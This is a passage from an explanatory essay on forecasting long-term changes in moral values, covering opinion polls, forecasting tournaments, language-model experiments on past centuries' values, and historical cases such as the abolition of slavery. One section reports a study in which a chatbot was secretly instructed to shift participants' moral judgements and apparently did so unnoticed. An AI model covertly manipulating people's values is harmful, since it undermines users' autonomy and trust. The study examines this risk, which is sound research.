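A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could move a whole population. Suppose that each year arguments persuade 5 per cent of a view's opponents to adopt it and 3 per cent of its supporters to abandon it. At 40 per cent support, support grows by 0.05 × 60 − 0.03 × 40 = 1.8 percentage points a year. This growth slows as support rises, and support settles at 62.5 per cent, where equal numbers of people switch in each direction. So an argument advantage need not lead to agreement, even after centuries of debate.

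To test the theory, the researchers asked people which kinds of argument could support each view, and compared the answers with 44 years of American polls. The study covered 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Views with a larger advantage in arguments gained support faster, among both liberals and conservatives. Supporters of same-sex marriage could appeal to fairness, while opponents relied on authority and purity. Both sides had strong arguments on euthanasia, and opinion moved more slowly.

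These results are impressive, but the researchers already had the polls when they tested the theory. The people who judged the arguments also did so after most of the change had happened. They may have found fairness a natural argument for same-sex marriage partly because supporters had been winning with it for years. The judges mostly agreed with each other whichever side they took, which rules out simple partisanship but not this kind of hindsight.

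Experiments can test the persuasion step separately. Jansson and Strimling gave 375 people moral arguments about nine issues to see whether appeals to harm and fairness sway everyone, while appeals to authority, loyalty and purity sway conservatives. Their results support the theory's assumption that people respond to the kinds of argument they already consider relevant. Such an experiment can't show that these arguments caused decades of change in a whole country.

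Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, set a harder test. Before the release of the 2020 GSS data, they predicted how opinion would have moved since 2018 and committed to comparing their accuracy with that of a no-change forecast. Two years is a short time for this test, because a view gaining 0.8 points a year would rise by only 1.6 points, which is within the sampling error of a survey of two or three thousand people. The pandemic also forced the GSS to replace most of its face-to-face interviews with online questionnaires, and people may answer moral questions differently without an interviewer. The researchers also made forecasts for 2030, which should be easier to judge.

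*Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025) extends the test beyond America, to 18 moral questions from the World Values Survey and its European sister survey and 15 from another international programme. If, as the theory holds, people everywhere respond to arguments about harm and fairness, tolerance should be rising everywhere. But the averages for Asia and Africa have hardly moved on the values that have diverged most. Strimling told the magazine Nautilus that "you also need to make sure that the questions are being discussed". That explanation is plausible for countries where defending gay rights is dangerous. But forecasters would have to measure beforehand how freely people discuss an issue. Otherwise, they could explain away any failed prediction by saying that people had not discussed the issue enough.

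### What recent polls show

Some long trends have continued, such as the decline in American support for the death penalty. Gallup found in October 2025 that 52 per cent of Americans favoured it for murder, down from a peak of 80 per cent in 1994 and the lowest figure in more than fifty years.

The decline of American Christianity, by contrast, seems to have stalled. The Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study, released in February 2025, found that 62 per cent of adults were Christian, down from 78 per cent in 2007, but the share had stayed between 60 and 64 per cent since 2019. This is odd, because 80 per cent of the oldest adults were Christian and only 46 per cent of the youngest. With 2 per cent of adults replaced each year, that 34-point gap should lower the share by about 0.7 points a year, or 3.4 points over five years. Random variation between polls could hide a fall of that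 size. If the stall is real, something has been offsetting cohort replacement, and a forecaster would need to know what it is and how long it will last.

Gallup found that Republican support for same-sex marriage, which had been rising, fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2025. Support among all Americans slipped from 71 per cent in 2023 to 68 per cent in 2025, which could be chance. Some of the Republican decline may reflect changes in who calls themselves a Republican. The rest is a problem for the moral argument theory, since people can appeal to fairness as easily as they could in 2022 and still discuss the issue. Inglehart's claim in *Cultural Evolution* that insecurity makes people rally round strong leaders and reject outsiders could explain the decline, but only if Republicans had become less secure in those three years and Democrats, whose support stayed high, had not.

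### Beyond the range of the data

The longest of these surveys cover about half a century, roughly the time it takes to replace an adult population once. A trend can look permanent for much of that time and then reverse. American support for the death penalty rose from 42 per cent in 1966 to 80 per cent in 1994. Extending that trend would have predicted near-unanimous support by now, but support has fallen since.

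Researchers can also track only values that surveys asked about early enough. GSS interviewers first asked about same-sex marriage in 1988 and did not ask again until 2004, so they missed much of the early change in opinion on an issue that became a standard example of rapid moral change. The World Values Survey has included more than a thousand questions over the years, but the study of divergence could use only 40 of them, because most had not appeared in every round.

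The societies in these surveys range in wealth from about $500 to $65,000 a person in one of Inglehart and Welzel's comparisons, but all their members are humans who grow up, age and die. Hanson applies the link between income and values to ems, who would earn little. The 2005 formula also requires a figure for a society's cultural zone, which nobody has for ems. Moving from the lowest human zone figure to the highest changes the predicted score as much as $51,000 of income would, so a guess about the ems' cultural heritage could affect the prediction more than their low income does.

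Cohort replacement would also work differently among ems. In human societies it can shift average opinion by at most 2 points a year, because people take decades to grow up and to die. Copying ems has no such limit, so the average opinion of em society could change before anyone could survey it.

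## Tests of forecasters and experiments on judging moral change

Surveys can show how the average answer has changed, but a forecaster still has to judge whether the change will continue. Researchers have tested how well people make these forecasts, mostly over short periods. Others have studied how people judge past changes in values, including changes in their own values.

### A tournament for social scientists

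*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments in which teams of researchers predicted 12 monthly series for the United States. Six series measured bias against African Americans, bias against Asian Americans, and the stereotype that links men with careers and women with family. Each of these had an *explicit* version, which recorded what people said, and an *implicit* one, which timed how fast they paired words or groups. Three more series came from polls and tracked support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and the gap between the two parties' approval of the president. The last three were life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion, which the organisers estimated from the language of tweets.

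Only some of these series track anything close to values. Those on explicit racial attitudes and party support do, but the one on how cheerful Americans sound on Twitter does not.

For the first tournament, 86 teams saw data from January 2017 to March 2020 and predicted every month from May 2020 to April 2021. They could choose which series to forecast, and they submitted 359 forecasts. In November 2020 the organisers supplied six more months of data, let the teams revise their predictions and admitted new teams. In the second tournament, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts for the remaining six months.

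To compare series on different scales, the organisers divided a team's average error by the amount the series had typically moved from one month to the next before the tournament. If support for a party usually moved by half a point a month and a team missed by 1.5 points on average, the team scored 3. A score of 1 means that the team's average error was the same as that of someone who, in the years before the tournament, had always guessed that next month would be the same as this month. In the first tournament the average score was above 1, and so worse than this benchmark, on nine of the 12 series. The benchmark is harsh because the teams had to forecast up to a year ahead during a pandemic.

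Baseline models that forecast the same months are a fairer comparison. The organisers used three: the average of past data, a straight line through past data, and a *random walk*, which starts from the latest figure and adds random changes like those of the past. In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three on only one series, explicit stereotypes about gender and careers. In the second, they beat all three on five series, all measures of bias. Their errors on political polarisation in that tournament were about twice as large as those of the straight line.

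Requiring the scientists to beat all three rules is also somewhat unfair, because nobody knows in advance which rule will do best. The scientists beat the three rules' average performance on three series in the first tournament and seven in the second.

The organisers also paid 802 members of the American public £3.65 each to make forecasts from the same data. Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public. They did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and the two measures of gender stereotypes, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction.

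About four in ten forecasts relied on theory or intuition alone. These were less accurate than forecasts that used past data, and in the first tournament they were no more accurate than the public's. Among teams that used statistics, those with simpler models did better. Teams were also more accurate if a member had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. None of these differences was large. Once the Forecasting Collaborative allowed for some series being harder to predict than others, everything it had recorded about teams and methods explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

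The pandemic accounts for part of the poor result. Errors in the first tournament were larger in the first six months than in the last six, whereas forecasts normally become less accurate as they age. Many series jumped in the spring and summer of 2020 and then drifted back, but the teams had started from figures that predated the jump. Teams that entered both tournaments predicted the same six months better on their second attempt, with an average score of 1.99 instead of 2.54. But teams that joined in November did just as well as those revising earlier forecasts, so the improvement seems to have come from the new data rather than from practice.

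The organisers had chosen these subjects because there were published theories about how disease and isolation should affect them. The pandemic was therefore a chance to use those theories, but most of the time they did not help, though social scientists might do better in a calmer year.

### What one year shows about a century

Slow trends are almost invisible in a single year, so people might be able to forecast values over a century even if experts can barely beat a forecast of "no change" over a year.

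Suppose that an index of some value rises by an average of 0.5 points a year, and that random events also shift it by about 2 points a year, up or down. A forecaster who knows the trend exactly will beat a forecast of no change in only 55 per cent of one-year tests. Over a century, the trend adds 50 points, while the random shifts partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of time and is typically about 20 points. The forecaster then beats a forecast of no change about 89 per cent of the time. Inglehart's 1971 forecast is a real example. A test in 1972 would probably have reflected that year's economy more than the generation gap he had found.

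A failed one-year test is therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster doesn't know the trend. A forecaster who knows it would fail 45 per cent of these tests and one who is guessing would fail 50 per cent, so a failure is 0.9 times as likely from the first as from the second. If an observer had been 50 per cent confident that the forecaster knew the trend, one failure should reduce that to about 47 per cent. Twelve independent failures would reduce it to about 22 per cent, but the 12 series in the tournament were not independent, since one pandemic disturbed them all.

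The same arithmetic does not justify confidence in forecasts for the next century, because the 89 per cent assumes that the trend never changes speed. If its speed also changes at random, by about 0.1 points a year from one year to the next, the effect would be unnoticeable over one year. Over a century, it would typically shift the result by nearly 60 points, more than the trend itself, and the forecaster's chance of beating "no change" would fall to about 66 per cent. A one-year tournament cannot distinguish a steady trend from one whose speed varies, though long records can to some extent, and in the long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues the errors did grow with the number of years.

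Teams that relied on theory without data forecast poorly, and confidence did not indicate accuracy, even though the teams were working on familiar subjects in their own time. These findings may carry over to forecasts about distant societies better than the scores do. Such forecasts rely much more on theory, and the forecasters never get a second tournament in which to correct themselves.

### Forecasting with models of past centuries

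Another way to test a forecasting method is to apply it to the past, where the outcomes are known. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with language models in *ProgressGym*. They worried that AI could cause value lock-in, and wanted to know whether it could instead learn how morals had changed and predict how they would change next.

The researchers further trained separate copies of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st. Each copy was meant to answer moral questions as a person of its century would. They then described each copy's values with 19 numbers, covering matters such as its willingness to deceive, its concern for fairness and its general view of the world.

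In the prediction task, an algorithm moves through the nine centuries in order. At each step it receives the moral preferences of that century's model and uses them to train an AI. The researchers compare the AI's values with those of every century's model, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of values have the same profile. To reward foresight, they replace each century's similarity with the highest found in that century or any later one. If an AI's similarities to three successive centuries are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, it earns 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.8. If they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, it earns 0.9 three times, or 2.7. The maximum score for the whole task is 45.

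The simplest algorithms train the AI on the preferences of the current century. The others extrapolate, one by extending a straight line one century ahead and another by extending a curve two centuries ahead. Each algorithm could keep training the same AI or start afresh in every century. It could also use either of two standard methods of training on preferences: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a second model to score answers, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a scoring model.

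| Score out of 45 | RLHF, same AI | RLHF, afresh | DPO, same AI | DPO, afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow current values | 23.3 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Extend a straight line | 5.1 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
| Extend a curve | 18.1 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

An algorithm that makes no predictions got the highest score in a task designed to reward prediction. With DPO, more ambitious extrapolation gave slightly lower scores. With RLHF, extending the curve did best, but those scores are erratic. Repeated training sometimes destroyed an AI's ability to follow instructions, and it then scored zero for that century. Qiu and colleagues think extending the curve did well because it was more stable, and they call all these results exploratory.

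The straight-line method was also unlikely to discover much. The algorithm records a preference between two answers as +1 or −1. If the preference was +1 in both of the last two centuries, the line is flat and predicts +1 again. If the preference has just switched from −1 to +1, the line predicts +3, a stronger version of the new view. It never predicts that a preference will reverse. Someone using this method after two centuries in which people accepted slavery would have predicted that people would accept it in the next century too.

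A more basic problem with the test is that Llama 3 had learned from modern text before anyone trained it on old books, so even the model of the 16th century had already been trained on text about the 20th. Another modern language model had cleaned the old texts and put them into modern English. The models of all nine centuries gave similar answers on the moral foundations. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but modern values left over from the original training would produce the same result. They acknowledge that their models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends. The old texts were also almost entirely in English, and the mixture of books, newspapers and legal documents changed over time. Even with perfect models, researchers could not extrapolate to a moral concept that no one had yet thought of.

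Later developers have dealt with the contamination by training models from scratch on old text alone. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) lists four such models: TimeCapsuleLLM, TypewriterLM, GPT-1900 and Talkie. The makers of Talkie, one of the largest, trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930. If someone trained a series of such models with cut-off dates from 1900 to 2000, researchers could ask each one to predict the next decade's opinions and check its answers against polls. Nobody seems to have published such a test of values yet.

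### How people misjudge change

People who forecast values without data rely on their sense of how values change, and experiments suggest this sense is unreliable. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, what 30-year-olds predicted with what 40-year-olds remembered, since both were describing the decade from 30 to 40. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older recalled.

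The gap would also appear if the predictions were right and the memories wrong. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed since 30, then 30-year-olds who correctly predict little change will seem to be underestimating it. The researchers compared their personality results with a study that had measured the same people twice, about a decade apart, and found that actual change was close to what people recalled. This supports the accuracy of people's memories of their personality, but the comparison didn't cover values.

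People may also expect their values to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a man thinks security is equally likely to become one point more or one point less important to him. If a researcher asks him to predict how he will rate it in ten years, his best single answer is today's rating, which looks like a prediction of no change. Asking how much he expects to change, in either direction, would avoid this problem.

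In Inglehart's surveys, birth cohorts became only slightly less materialist over 35 years, so people who expect their basic values to stay much the same may often be right. But individual changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. Even if people do underestimate how much they will change, a forecaster may not make the same mistake about a society, where much of the change comes from younger generations replacing older ones.

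In *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change* (2022), Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana asked Americans how public opinion on dozens of issues had changed over the decades, and compared the answers with polls from the time. People misjudged most of the changes. They usually overestimated how far opinion had moved in a liberal direction, because they thought earlier Americans were more conservative than they actually were.

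A mistake of this kind distorts any forecast that extends the remembered trend. Suppose support for some view rose from 50 to 70 per cent over 40 years, but a forecaster believes it started at 30. Extending the true trend of half a point a year gives 80 per cent in 20 years, but she would extend a trend of one point a year and forecast 90. She could correct the error by looking up old polls, but for many moral questions there are none.

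People also tend to think that others have become less kind and honest over time. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Mastroianni and Gilbert reported this belief in surveys from at least 60 countries and argued that it is mistaken. People's survey ratings of their contemporaries' morality have hardly changed over the years. They suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers, which makes the present look bad, and that people's bad memories fade faster than their good ones, which makes the past look better.

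Stable answers would be misleading if people had lowered their standards as behaviour got worse. But Yakura and colleagues cite an analysis of experiments in which American strangers could cooperate or act selfishly, and in which cooperation appears to have increased since the 1950s. These experiments test only one kind of decency, but they are evidence against a general decline.

Someone can overestimate how much more liberal society has become and also believe that people have become worse, because the first belief is about opinions on public issues and the second is about everyday conduct. A forecaster might hold both beliefs and expect a future that is more tolerant but less kind.

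### Talking to 1930

Yakura and colleagues tested whether contact with the past could weaken the belief in moral decline. They recruited 240 people in Britain and the United States and randomly assigned 121 to talk to Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1930, and 119 to talk to GPT-5.5, a modern model. Participants chatted with their model and then tried to predict both the verdict and the reason it would give when completing sentences on moral subjects, such as a wife going out to work although her husband earns enough for them both. Before and after these tasks, they rated how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7.

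At the start, both groups thought that people had valued these things more a century ago. Among those who talked to Talkie, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating of people today stayed about the same, so the perceived decline of 0.80 points disappeared. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, the perceived decline fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.54 points. The share of participants who said that people value such qualities less today than 100 years ago fell from 61 to 41 per cent with Talkie, and from 54 to 50 per cent with GPT-5.5.

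The experiment measured what living people believe about the past, and the researchers say it does not show what people in 1930 believed. Talkie learned from published texts that were preserved, and the people who produced them were more literate and better connected than most. Those texts contain little evidence of how ordinary people spoke, and even less about marginalised groups. Yakura and colleagues regard Talkie's answers as an extension of the surviving written record.

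They also compared Talkie's verdicts on eight questions with the earliest Gallup polls to ask them, and the two agreed on five. Someone tossing a coin would match at least five more than a third of the time. Even close agreement would not have settled whether Talkie's verdicts reflect the period it is supposed to represent, because the polls were taken after that period, between 1936 and 1969.

The result also doesn't show that participants ended up with a more accurate view of the past. The 12 sentences in the pool covered contested subjects, including interracial marriage, homosexuality and women in high office, and the two models disagreed on ten of them. Participants who read harsh verdicts on these subjects may have concluded that people in 1930 cared less about kindness in general, which the verdicts don't establish. The surveys used as evidence for the illusion of moral decline don't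 go back to 1930, so nobody knows the correct rating for that year.

Besides the difference in dates, Talkie is smaller and less capable than the other model and writes in an older style. Its users knew they were talking to a model of the past, and some may have guessed what the experiment was about. Talkie's makers have also released a similar model trained on modern text, which would be a better control. The researchers measured the effect within minutes of the conversation and don't know whether it lasts.

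Participants who talked to Talkie were not significantly more likely than the others to say that they had reconsidered their own values, though one reported wondering "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking".

### Chatbots as a new cause of change

Talkie had no instructions to persuade anyone, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave a modern chatbot such instructions in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Their 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong and 23 years old on average, rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promoted a relative despite her poor performance. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. They rated everything again immediately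 afterwards, and 47 of them did so again 14 to 16 days later.

The persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. It argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, which happened with only 26 of the people who returned, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the other scenarios changed little. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, though they don't seem to have asked participants directly.

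Because the chatbot pushed everyone towards the middle, its effect is hard to distinguish from the tendency of extreme ratings to become less extreme when people repeat them, which happens because some were high or low by chance. The control scenarios do not rule this out, because they mixed high and low ratings, whose opposite drifts would cancel in the average. The researchers report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but it would be easier to dismiss if the chatbot had pushed people in a randomly chosen direction.

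Two of their other claims go beyond the evidence. They write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings at the end did not differ significantly from those taken right after the conversation. They also suggest that chatbots may change people's minds more durably than other people do, but no participant discussed the scenarios with a human. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers was weak and inconsistent, so people who come to judge an act less harshly won't necessarily want a lighter punishment for it.

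Still, if the effect is real, forecasters have a new cause of value change to consider. The long-running surveys cover decades in which people heard conflicting moral arguments from relatives, colleagues, clergy and the press. Teng and colleagues put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at about 900 million. If one model favours the same views in millions of conversations, it could move opinion in many countries at once, more like a period effect than cohort replacement. A model that moved everyone towards the middle, as the one in Hong Kong did, might make a country's people more alike while barely changing the country's average.

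It is hard to forecast from the experiment how far this will happen. Its chatbot followed instructions to persuade, unlike most chatbots in ordinary use. Its participants were few and young, they judged invented cases, and the experiment followed them for at most 16 days. A company can also change a model's instructions in an afternoon, which might reverse the model's influence before the next survey round.

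## Evidence from history and from comparing societies

Surveys and experiments cover a few decades at most. Historians can follow values over centuries and anthropologists can compare hundreds of societies, so their evidence should suit long forecasts better. But it helps only if the major changes in values had general causes, such as growing wealth, that a forecaster could have recognised in advance. General causes alone would not have been enough to forecast a *contingent* change, meaning one that depended on events that could easily have gone otherwise.

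### The abolition of slavery

Slavery was a normal institution in much of the world until the late 18th century, and no country's law permits it today. In 1787, twelve men in London, nine of them Quakers (members of a small Protestant group opposed to violence), founded a society to end the slave trade. Parliament banned British slave trading in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Other countries followed, often under British pressure. Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, in 1888.

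The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation for abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped start British industry, which then grew so large that the sugar colonies mattered much less, and the planters lost their protectors. Later historians showed that slavery was still very profitable when Britain gave it up. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) cites an estimate that Britain's efforts against slavery cost it about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

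Another part of Williams's argument, that an economy can stop needing slavery while slaveholders still profit from it, has held up better. Wright (2020) points out that American cotton prices eventually returned to their pre-war level after the Civil War and emancipation, so textile mills could evidently get cheap cotton without slavery. This helps to explain how an industrial country could afford abolition, though being able to afford a reform doesn't guarantee that people will want it.

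The historian Christopher Leslie Brown makes the main case for contingency in *Moral Capital* (2006). He argues that many people had long thought slavery wrong, but people seldom act on such beliefs. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he compares them with people today who know that eating animals is cruel and do it anyway. The American Revolution made slavery a political issue, because American patriots blamed British merchants for it and the British blamed American planters. After losing the war, some of the British elite wondered what was wrong with their empire, and opposing the slave trade became a way to show virtue. This required little sacrifice from most Britons, since they owned no slaves. Had the American colonies stayed in the empire, the planters' lobby would have been larger and Parliament more afraid of provoking it.

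Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast, run by a careers advice organisation, that the most unlikely step was the birth of the antislavery movement. From 1787 to 1838 Britain always had an antislavery lobby, which could wait for politics to turn in its favour. Two events that had little to do with slavery helped it. A short-lived government that happened to include several opponents of the slave trade took office in 1806, and the electoral reform of 1832 brought in a more sympathetic Parliament. Animal Charity Evaluators, which studied abolition as a model for other campaigns, similarly concluded that Britain would not have banned the trade in 1807 without an organised movement, but that the movement would probably have won about as quickly even if slavery had seemed more valuable.

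If Brown is right, whether anyone could have forecast abolition depends on when they were writing. Condorcet, writing in the 1790s, could observe an abolitionist movement that did not exist in 1750.

MacAskill goes further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), suggesting that legal slavery could still be widespread today if history had gone differently. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Brown stresses the unusual moment in which activists acted, while MacAskill stresses the choices they made. A forecaster could conceivably learn to recognise such moments, but would find it much harder to predict what a few individuals will do.

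Neither writer offers a probability. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the 19th-century changes were "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says about today's consensus against slavery, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent". He adds that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) complains that MacAskill credits moral campaigners and neglects revolt, war and politics. The omission affects the argument about contingency, because the more routes lead to an outcome, the less it depends on any one of them. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791 and went on to overthrow the richest slave colony in the Americas, and slavery in the United States ended through a civil war. However, enslaved people had rebelled for millennia without such lasting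 success, and the Haitians rose up during France's own revolution. Schliesser also mentions that many cultures did without slavery, which makes a world free of it seem less extraordinary.

### The case for deeper causes

Figueroa and Fouka tested whether industry produced support for abolition. They collected about 12,000 petitions that British towns sent to Parliament against slavery or the slave trade between 1788 and 1833, and compared 9,134 parishes. Towns with more industry might have differed in other ways, so the researchers used underground coal and the sites of 15th-century water mills to predict where industry would grow, since neither was the result of support for abolition. As industry expanded nationally, parishes with these advantages sent more petitions.

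Manufacturers themselves played a large part. They were the largest occupational group among the identified signatories of a Manchester petition of 1806, and they tended to sign earlier than others. MPs with industrial interests were more likely to vote against slavery in 1833. Only one of these industrial MPs had links to colonial plantations, whereas 30 per cent of merchant MPs, 15 per cent of the landed gentry and 7 per cent of the nobility had links to slave ownership.

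Self-interest is only part of the explanation, since the nobility had little at stake and still did not favour abolition. The industrialists also spoke more often about harm and fairness, even in debates on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who already held liberal values and had little to lose. Santin (2014) analysed the parliamentary debates and found that moral appeals did not fully explain abolition either, because the 1807 ban passed when abolitionist MPs added more economic arguments.

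This is good evidence about who joined the movement, though the paper has not been peer reviewed. It is weaker evidence about why the movement existed, because comparing parishes cannot detect a cause that affected all of them at once, such as the loss of America. Industry could have spread a campaign that would not have started without the war, in which case Brown and the economists would both be right.

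### One history, few trials

Independent abolitionist movements in several unconnected societies would be strong evidence that abolition had deeper causes, but the historical record contains few, if any. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Philadelphia Quakers helped found an antislavery society in 1775, and Vermont outlawed slavery in its 1777 constitution. Both came before the London antislavery society, but Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic belonged to one religious network and lived through the same political crisis. The founder of France's main abolitionist society got the idea partly from a visit to London. China's rulers restricted slavery several times over the centuries, but it kept returning.

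Another test is whether related reforms advanced together, as they should have if they shared one general cause. Figueroa and Fouka found that industrialising parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities. Brown warns that such campaigns were not separate, and that the women's rights movement, for example, grew out of antislavery and learned from it. Nazi Germany is one counterexample. It was an industrial country with a long Enlightenment tradition, but it used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War.

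A single history provides only weak evidence for one theory over another. If one theory gave slavery a 95 per cent chance of ending by now and another gave it 30 per cent, its end would be about 3.2 times as likely on the first theory. Someone who had thought the theories equally plausible should then give the first a probability of 76 per cent. If ten isolated worlds had all abolished slavery, that outcome would be more than 100,000 times as likely on the first theory. Nearly 200 countries have outlawed slavery, but most of them were responding to one another or to Britain, so together they provide little more evidence than one independent case.

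### Energy and values

Farming provides more independent cases to compare than abolition does, because people in the Middle East, China, Mexico and the Andes, among other places, each took it up separately. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris (2015) uses this longer record to argue that the way a society gets its energy shapes its values. Foragers, who live on wild plants and animals, capture perhaps 5,000 kilocalories per person per day, counting fuel as well as food. Farmers capture roughly 10,000 to 30,000, and Americans today more than 200,000. Morris summarises the typical attitudes of each kind of society roughly as follows.

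| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political hierarchy | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Inequality of wealth | Bad | Good | Tolerable |
| Men ranking above women | Tolerable | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Tolerable | Tolerable or bad | Bad |

Foragers own little that they can't carry, and they can walk away from a bully, so nobody can easily rule them or grow rich. Farmers depend on land, which some families inherit and others don't. They also need leaders to organise defence and large works, and those leaders suppress private violence because it interferes with taxation. In Morris's account, men control women more tightly because they want to be sure who will inherit the farm. Fossil fuels then make muscle less valuable and reward large, open markets where anyone can work and buy.

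Morris draws on archaeology, anthropology, biology and history. Researchers can compare the sizes of ancient houses and the contents of graves, observe modern foragers, and read what farming societies wrote about kings and wives. Morris also recalls meeting a farmer in a Greek village in 1982 who was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him carrying a heavy sack. When asked, the farmer explained that she wasn't riding because she had no donkey.

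The independent origins of farming support the first half of the theory well. The peoples of the Americas had been separated from those of Eurasia for more than ten thousand years, yet both developed kings, nobles and large differences of wealth once they farmed on a large scale. The second half has much less support, because large-scale industry based on fossil fuels arose only once, in Britain, and British ideas spread with it. It is therefore hard to tell whether coal would have produced liberal values in a country that had never encountered them. The Gulf monarchies do not fit the theory easily, since they use enormous amounts of energy and kept hereditary rule. Morris could answer that they mostly sold fuel instead of industrialising with it, but then energy capture per person is not enough to predict a society's values.

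The classicist Richard Seaford is one of four commentators who reply to Morris in the same volume. He asks whose needs a society's values serve, and objects that other people may not share the beliefs of the ruling class. This is a serious objection to the evidence about farmers, because few peasants left writings. In the English revolt of 1381, the preacher John Ball told rebels that God had created no lords or serfs. Some farmers may have put up with hierarchy without approving of it.

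The historian Jonathan Spence complains that broad categories and measurements miss what life in these societies was like. This matters less for predicting averages, but a forecast of the average farming society would have described classical Athens poorly, because its male citizens governed themselves.

Like Danaher, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard separates the values people hold from those they ought to hold. She doubts that people could keep valuing things as they do if they believed their values were merely what their economy required. If she is right, Morris's theory may apply less well to people who accept it. She also suggests that ideology can distort values, so farmers' approval of hierarchy may tell us little about what they would have endorsed on reflection. The novelist Margaret Atwood asks what would happen to modern values if the energy supply collapsed. Morris's sequence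 of three stages offers no clear guide to such a future.

The Humanist's reviewer of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* suspects that Morris's claim that "each age gets the thought it needs" is a tautology. If the only evidence that an age needed some value is that people held it, nothing could disprove the theory. Morris avoids this problem where he explains beforehand why a way of life should reward a value, as he does with foragers and equality. But the problem remains when he expects a coming revolution in energy to make many of today's values less useful, because that forecast is too vague to score unless he also names the values that will replace them.

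### Foragers, farmers and the rich

Hanson draws a related contrast between foragers and farmers in *The Age of Em* and on his blog. He describes foragers as egalitarian, generous with food, relaxed about sex and fond of leisure, and farmers as caring more about work, property, marriage, religion and rank. He thinks evolution shaped people for the forager's life, and that farming communities used religion, social pressure and the fear of hunger to make them behave otherwise. In his view, these pressures weaken as people become rich, and people drift back towards foragers' attitudes. For the same reason, he expects poor ems to become more like farmers.

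Morris and Hanson agree that farming made people more accepting of hierarchy, but they disagree about why this later changed. Morris thinks industrial societies reward new values, while Hanson thinks wealth lets forager values return. Hanson's account explains how foragers could be both poor and egalitarian, which is puzzling if modern surveys are read as showing that wealth itself produces liberal values. His account explains attitudes to violence less well, because if foragers tolerated more violence than people do now, as Morris believes, the modern dislike of violence can't be a return to forager values.

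The two theories give different forecasts for a society that uses a lot of energy while its members stay poor. Energy use and income have risen together in most industrial countries, so there are few historical cases to test these forecasts against. Em society, as Hanson imagines it, would combine high energy use with poverty.

### Moral rules in 60 societies, then 256

The changes that Morris and Hanson describe leave some values untouched. Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for those in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They started from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and they derived seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere should consider good:

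- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting what others already possess

They tested this with the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular peoples). They chose a standard sample of 60 societies from different cultural areas and took passages about ethics from more than 600 sources. Coders recorded whether each passage mentioned any of the seven behaviours and, if so, whether people judged the behaviour good or bad.

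The coders found 962 such judgements, and 961 were favourable. The one exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where people could admire a man who stole openly because it showed that he feared nobody. Most of the seven rules appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world. Fair division appeared much less often than the others, perhaps because fewer societies cared about it, or only because fewer anthropologists wrote it down.

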